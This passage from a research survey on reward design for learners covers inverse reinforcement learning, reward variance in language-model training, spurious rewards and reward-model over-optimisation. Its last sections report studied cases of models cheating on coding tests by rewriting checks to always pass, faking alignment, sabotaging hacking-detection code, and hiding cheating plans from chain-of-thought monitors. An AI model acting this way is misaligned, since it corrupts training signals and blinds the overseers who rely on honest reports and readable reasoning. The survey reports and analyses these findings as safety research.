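*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a detailed model of mistakes with an assumed limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. A tight limit rules out the possibility that the person wants cell 0 but walks the other way. The person might still simply like walking right, so the learner would also need to watch them in a different corridor.

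### Finding bias by intervening

Even a simple bias can be impossible to detect from choices alone. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and an observer who sees only the choices. Suppose that two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, and that the user notices 90% of successes but mistakes 20% of failures for successes. To this user, the options seem to succeed 76% and 48% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really had those success rates would behave identically, so the observer can only guess which user it is watching.

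An observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe, by intervening to make a user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives up the option, while a biased one discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, if the user was initially confident enough in the option, a finite number of failures distinguishes the two kinds of user as reliably as the observer wishes. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on belief. For instance, a user who overlooks some successes but recognises every failure reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased user does.

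Researchers can make the opposite mistake and find bias where there is none. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, fitted a standard learning model to simulated learners that updated their beliefs correctly, and the fit wrongly indicated confirmation bias. Correct learners revise their beliefs less as evidence accumulates, so they switch options less often, as learners with confirmation bias also do.

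### Larger tasks

Earlier experiments with cooperative games had around ten possible objectives. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible objectives in a version of the video game Minecraft, described in *AssistanceZero*. An assistant helps a person build a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, and each block adds 1 to the reward if it belongs there and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. A standard learning method learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early blocks were wrong. AssistanceZero instead uses a network to predict the house and the person's next action, and a separate planner uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does.

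Working with a simulated person, the assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human expert reduced them only to 241. Real participants rated the new assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitation-trained assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. They were impressed that after they removed one wrong block, the new assistant would remove others like it.

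The experiment also tested models of people. Two models that only maximised reward finished at least 96% of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42%. These models also predicted individual actions badly. Models that imitated recorded play predicted actions well but built too slowly. A model that combined imitation with planning finished 44% and produced the best assistants.

Laidlaw and colleagues could build this model because they had assigned the participants their plans, so they knew the objective behind every recorded action. This satisfies Shah and colleagues' assumption that some objectives are known. That assumption is reasonable in a building game, but harder to meet when the objectives are what people want from their lives.

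The other recent work on larger tasks mostly shows that inferred rewards are useful for training. In *GRACE*, Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025) had language models write rewards as code to explain expert demonstrations, including some of phone use, and the rewards trained strong policies. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (2026) reports 96 training runs on physical robots. But a reward can be good for imitating someone without capturing what they want, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

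*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a language-model assistant that plays a cooperative game through conversation. The assistant's model of the user is deliberately made to differ from the user in the tests. This is more realistic than giving it a perfect model, though the user is still simulated.

### Would a deliberately different reward mislead the learner?

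A reward that the designer deliberately made different from the objective may mislead a learner that uses inverse reward design, depending on how accurately the learner models its own behaviour under that reward.

Suppose the corridor planner that looks one step ahead has the cell numbers as its reward, its designer chose from the three rewards tested there, and β is 10. If the learner knows how short-sighted it is, it can work out that the cell numbers take it straight to cell 3, for an objective return of 0.81. The other two rewards give 0.58 and 0. A designer who wanted it to reach cell 3 would therefore choose the cell numbers with probability 0.91, so the reward is good evidence for the true objective.

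If the learner instead models itself as a perfect planner, it calculates that the cell numbers would make it go back and forth forever. Under that model, a designer who wanted it to reach cell 3 would choose this reward about once in 3,300 times, so the learner would probably conclude that the designer wants it to keep moving between cells 1 and 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' implementation assumes a nearly optimal learner, so it can make this mistake. It can safely interpret potential-based shaping, which doesn't change how a nearly optimal learner behaves.

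A learner with an accurate model of itself may still be uncertain about the designer's objective. In the worms-and-fish experiment, a reward that favours worms suits a life of 20,000 steps whether the designer prefers fish or cares only about worms. A learner that took this reward literally would keep avoiding fish in a longer life, while one that treated it as evidence of the objective would at least have reason to ask which the designer prefers.

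A learner that infers the objective correctly can also lose the benefit of the helpful reward. If the short-sighted planner infers that the designer wants it in cell 3 and pursues that directly, it takes seven steps again instead of three. The planner should keep using the cell numbers to choose its moves and use the inferred objective to check the results. A designer who knows the objective can make this easier by giving the planner both rewards and labeling each one.

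## What makes a good reward for training a language model?

Developers of language models usually cannot write down their objective. They want answers that people would judge helpful and correct, but training needs a reward that a computer can calculate millions of times. The learner is a neural network already trained on a large body of text to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its policy gives the probability of each next token, and a run is one complete answer to a prompt.

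The reward for an answer usually comes from a reward model, a *rubric*, or an automatic check. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and it then gives the answer a score. A rubric lists criteria, and a second language model checks the answer against each one. An automatic check compares the answer with a known solution, or runs the program the model wrote, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Researchers call training with a reward model *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, and training with automatic checks *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

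Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the quantity to maximise as

average of r(x, y) − λ × KL(π, π₀)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the current policy, π₀ is the starting policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty helps the model keep the abilities it started with.

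In terms of the optimal reward problem, the designer's objective is what people really want from the answers, and the learner's reward is r minus the penalty. The learner's main limit is that it learns from its own answers, over a limited number of updates. If it would give an excellent answer only once in a million tries, a reward for that answer will almost never affect it.

### Why an accurate reward can teach slowly

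Benchmarks mostly rate reward models by *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs ranked in the right order. Razin and colleagues prove that a language model can improve very slowly even when trained with a perfectly accurate reward model. Learning speed also depends on *reward variance*, which measures how far apart the rewards are for the answers the language model is currently likely to give.

Suppose a model gives answers A and B 49.5% of the time each, and answer C 1% of the time. The designer values A at 0, B at 0.9 and C at 1. An accurate reward model scores them 0, 0.01 and 1. An inaccurate one scores them 0, 1 and 0.5, which wrongly puts B above C.

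Policy gradient makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the model's current average. With the accurate scores, that average is 0.015, and A and B are both just below it, so training barely moves the model from A to B. With the inaccurate scores, the average is 0.5, so B is far above it and A is far below. The inaccurate scores have about 25 times the variance of the accurate ones, and the model soon gives B nearly every time. This raises the model's value to the designer from 0.46 to about 0.9. The accurate scores would give a better result in a long enough run, because they eventually lead the model to C.

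The general theorem gives a minimum for the training time needed to raise the average of any reward, including the designer's own, by a set amount. The minimum grows in proportion to

(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore makes the minimum training time ten times as long. Low variance makes the gradient small, and Razin and colleagues show that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly during training.

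A second theorem compares two reward models for the same starting policy. One ranks every pair of answers correctly, but training with it raises the designer's reward arbitrarily slowly. The other ranks almost every pair wrongly but raises the designer's reward quickly, because it gives a much higher reward to one good answer that the policy already produces occasionally. The proof assumes that the policy stores a separate number for every possible answer and that training uses exact gradients. Neither is true of a real language model, so the theorem needed an experimental test.

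Razin and colleagues trained Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Human judgements are expensive, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the objective. They trained five reward models on its rankings, using different mixtures of Pythia's own answers and answers from an existing dataset. They made a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

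| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained on Pythia's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Model trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Model trained on the dataset's answers | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| The objective (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% |
| The objective with its scores moved together | 0.111 | 100% |

*All rewards are on the same scale. Two of the five trained reward models are left out.*

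Training on the perfectly accurate reward with low variance raised the objective much more slowly than training on less accurate rewards. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in the objective correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers. It correlated more strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of them built to have low variance, so the exact figures mean little.

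For the first couple of passes, Pythia also did better on the objective when trained with one of the less accurate reward models than when trained on the objective itself. This is an example of the optimal reward problem's central claim, in a learner far larger than the ones in the grids. But with more passes, the gain from the less accurate reward models levelled off sooner, and sometimes shrank.

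### The best teacher differs between models

Reward variance depends on which answers a model is likely to give, so the same reward can train one model well and another badly. For example, if a model passes an automatic check with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a model that passes half the time and 0.0099 for one that passes 1% of the time, even though the check is equally accurate for both.

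A popular training algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an *advantage*, and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A model that passes 1% of the time produces no passing answer in 85% of its groups of 16 answers. Every reward in such a group is 0, so no answer scores higher than the others and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

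Razin and colleagues prove a similar result for reward models. They construct two reward models and two families of starting policies that are equally good by the objective. Training with each reward model improves one family quickly and the other arbitrarily slowly. They also used four public reward models to train several language models from the Pythia and Llama families, and which reward model raised the objective most depended on the language model. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every language model. The reward it assigned rose the most in training, but it was too inaccurate to raise the objective the most.

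The value of accuracy also depends on how a system uses the reward. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, without any training. Only the order of the scores matters there, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. The same reward model could still be a poor choice for training the language model.

These results are the most direct confirmation in language models that a good reward depends on the learner. They include a proof and experiments that change the learner while keeping the objective fixed.

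### Random rewards and a mathematics test

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with rewards that carried little or no information about the right answer. Before this training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test.

| What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
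| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Models from the Llama and OLMo2 families gained little from the wrong and random rewards, or got worse.

Shao and colleagues traced much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code, which it did in 65% of its answers before training, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points.

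One version of OLMo2 wrote code in 98% of its answers, but it was right 21% of the time with code and 40% without. Rewarding it for format or for wrong answers made it worse. When Shao and colleagues withheld those rewards from any answer that contained Python, it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the same condition removed the benefit of the format reward. Whether a reward should discourage code therefore depends on how well the model uses code.

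It is less clear how a reward decided by coin toss can strengthen any habit, since it raises and lowers each answer's probability equally often. Shao and colleagues point to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much a token's probability can grow between one batch of answers and the next. With the usual limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one at 0.8 can rise to 0.96. Random updates might therefore favour what the model already tends to do. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism open, but the February 2026 version gives clipping as the main explanation.

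Chen, Li and colleagues dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. Their model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also found gains outside the Qwen family. For example, a Llama model trained on a stronger model's answers rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates on random rewards, before training became unstable and its score collapsed.

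Their own explanation is that stronger models lose less learning signal when rewards are random. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, replacing correct rewards with random ones reduces the total signal for the correct answers by n(G − n)/G on average. With 16 answers, that is 4 if half are correct and 1.75 if 14 are. Random rewards supply no signal on average, so this loss is the entire signal that correct rewards would have supplied. It is small for a model that is nearly always right because that model had little left to learn. This can explain why random rewards do little harm to a strong model, but not why they improve it.

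Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen had seen the test. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a test published later, it completed none. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the memory explanation by identifying layers in the network that seem to switch it from reasoning to recall.

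Memory of the test can't fully explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues found no comparable gain in a smaller Qwen model that may also have seen the test. Results for the original model also vary. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that training with random labels left Qwen2.5-Math-7B between 6.7% and 27.8% less accurate than before training. That experiment used a learning rate ten times that of Chen and colleagues, which may explain some of the difference.

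In the cleanest comparison, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two versions of OLMo2 on the same recorded answers with the same random rewards, in 16 pairs of runs. On average, the two versions gained 0.6 and 4.5 points with one set of answers, and 2.9 and 13.7 with the other. The number of correct answers that happened to earn a reward was identical within each pair, so Chen and colleagues' explanation cannot by itself account for the difference between the versions, which must come from something in the learners.

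*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, considers the cause unsettled. The experiments confirm that a reward's effect depends on the learner, but they don't show that random rewards are good ones. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the others changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a test the model has already seen can make a reward look better than it is. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends trying a new reward on several families of models and training with random rewards as a control.

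### How far can training trust a reward model?

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers, and it is most reliable on answers similar to those. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as a language model moves away from such answers. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of its comparisons. As they trained the language model against a smaller reward model, that reward model's score kept rising, while the large one's score rose at first and then fell. Researchers call this pattern *over-optimisation*.

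Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The large model's score followed

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

where α and β depend on the reward model. The second curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the peak, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Penalising divergence worked no better than stopping early, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model.

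In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one, unlike the larger networks in Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation. The policy with 6 billion parameters improved less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same divergence. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, however, and both are small by current standards.

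Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given amount of data can support. If people have made M comparisons and training may move the policy by a divergence of at most K, then

gain in the true reward ≤ σ √( 2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM) )

Here σ is the standard deviation of true rewards across answers, and p is the chance that any given answer is relevant to a new prompt. The formula treats training as a choice among random candidates. The best of n draws from a normal distribution rises only with the square root of log n, so each further improvement takes many more candidates and many more comparisons to tell them apart.

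More data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by about 37%. Increasing K much beyond log(pM) cannot raise that limit, and it gives the policy more opportunity to exploit errors in the reward model.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best gain at each amount of data fitted the square root of log M closely (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990). They selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written, so the formula still has to be tested on a policy that learns.

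Studies of over-optimisation support the idea that a good reward depends on the learner, but much more weakly than studies of reward variance do. In the over-optimisation studies, the safe amount of training depends mostly on the reward model and its data.

### Cheating on coding tests

Automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but a capable model can find ways around them. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI described several in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A model in training had to write code that passed a set of tests. It sometimes ended the program before the tests ran, or rewrote the function that checked its work to always report success.

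Whether a flawed check causes trouble depends partly on the learner. *Checking the Checkers* points out that a model can't exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers it. Factors other than ability also matter, since Llama-3.1-8B resisted reward hacking even after researchers had primed it, while Qwen models of similar size did not. A check that worked for one model may therefore fail for its successor.

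In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined what else a model learns when cheating is rewarded. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real training environments that were open to such cheating. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to behave badly in situations unrelated to passing tests. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims and, in 12% of trials, tried to sabotage code meant to detect reward hacking. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversation, but it still behaved badly as a coding agent.

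The researchers then kept the reward the same but told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still learned to cheat, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. They suggest that the model had learned from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing. If the instructions forbid cheating, rewarding it strengthens that whole pattern, but if they permit cheating, the model is only doing what it was told it could do.

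The two models earned the same reward in training and differed only in other situations, like the two networks in the corridor, one of which had learned to go right and the other to go to the flag. So what a reward teaches depends on how often the learner earns it and on what the learner already associates with the rewarded behaviour. The experiment shows that this kind of generalisation can happen, but not how often it does, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and picked environments where cheating would work.

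### Rubrics, steps and ungraded reasoning

Designers now use rubrics for tasks such as medical advice, where no automatic check exists. A rubric might give 5 points for telling a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance, 3 for asking about medication and −4 for recommending a wrong dose. Partial credit also helps a learner that can't yet produce a fully correct answer. If all 16 answers in a group would fail a single overall test, a rubric can still give the better ones higher scores, which restores some reward variance. However, the rubric may omit something important, or the model may learn to satisfy the grader without giving better advice.

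Rewards for individual steps of a solution serve a similar purpose. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI used reward models to choose among many solutions to each mathematics problem. A reward model trained on judgements of each step chose a correct solution about 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers. This tested the reward models on selecting solutions, where only accuracy matters. DeepSeek tried step rewards in training its R1 model in 2025 but gave them up, partly because steps were hard to define and judge and partly because of reward hacking.

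If every sound step earns 0.1, a model can earn more by splitting its solution into more steps, much as the simulated cyclist earned reward by riding in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids this if the designer uses the estimated chance of success as the potential. Without discounting, each step then earns the change in that chance. A solution whose chance goes from 0.2 to 0.5, down to 0.4 and up to 1 earns 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.8, however many steps the model splits it into.

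Many models also write out a *chain of thought*, the reasoning that precedes an answer, and the designer has to decide whether graders should see it. In Baker and colleagues' experiments, the model often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat, which made the cheating easy to detect. After enough training with a reward that penalised such reasoning, the model still cheated but no longer wrote down its plans.

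Baker and colleagues therefore recommend against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. Graders can score only the answer and the actions, while a separate monitor reads the reasoning and reports to the developers. The designer gives up using the reasoning in the reward so that the reasoning stays reliable for judging the learner.
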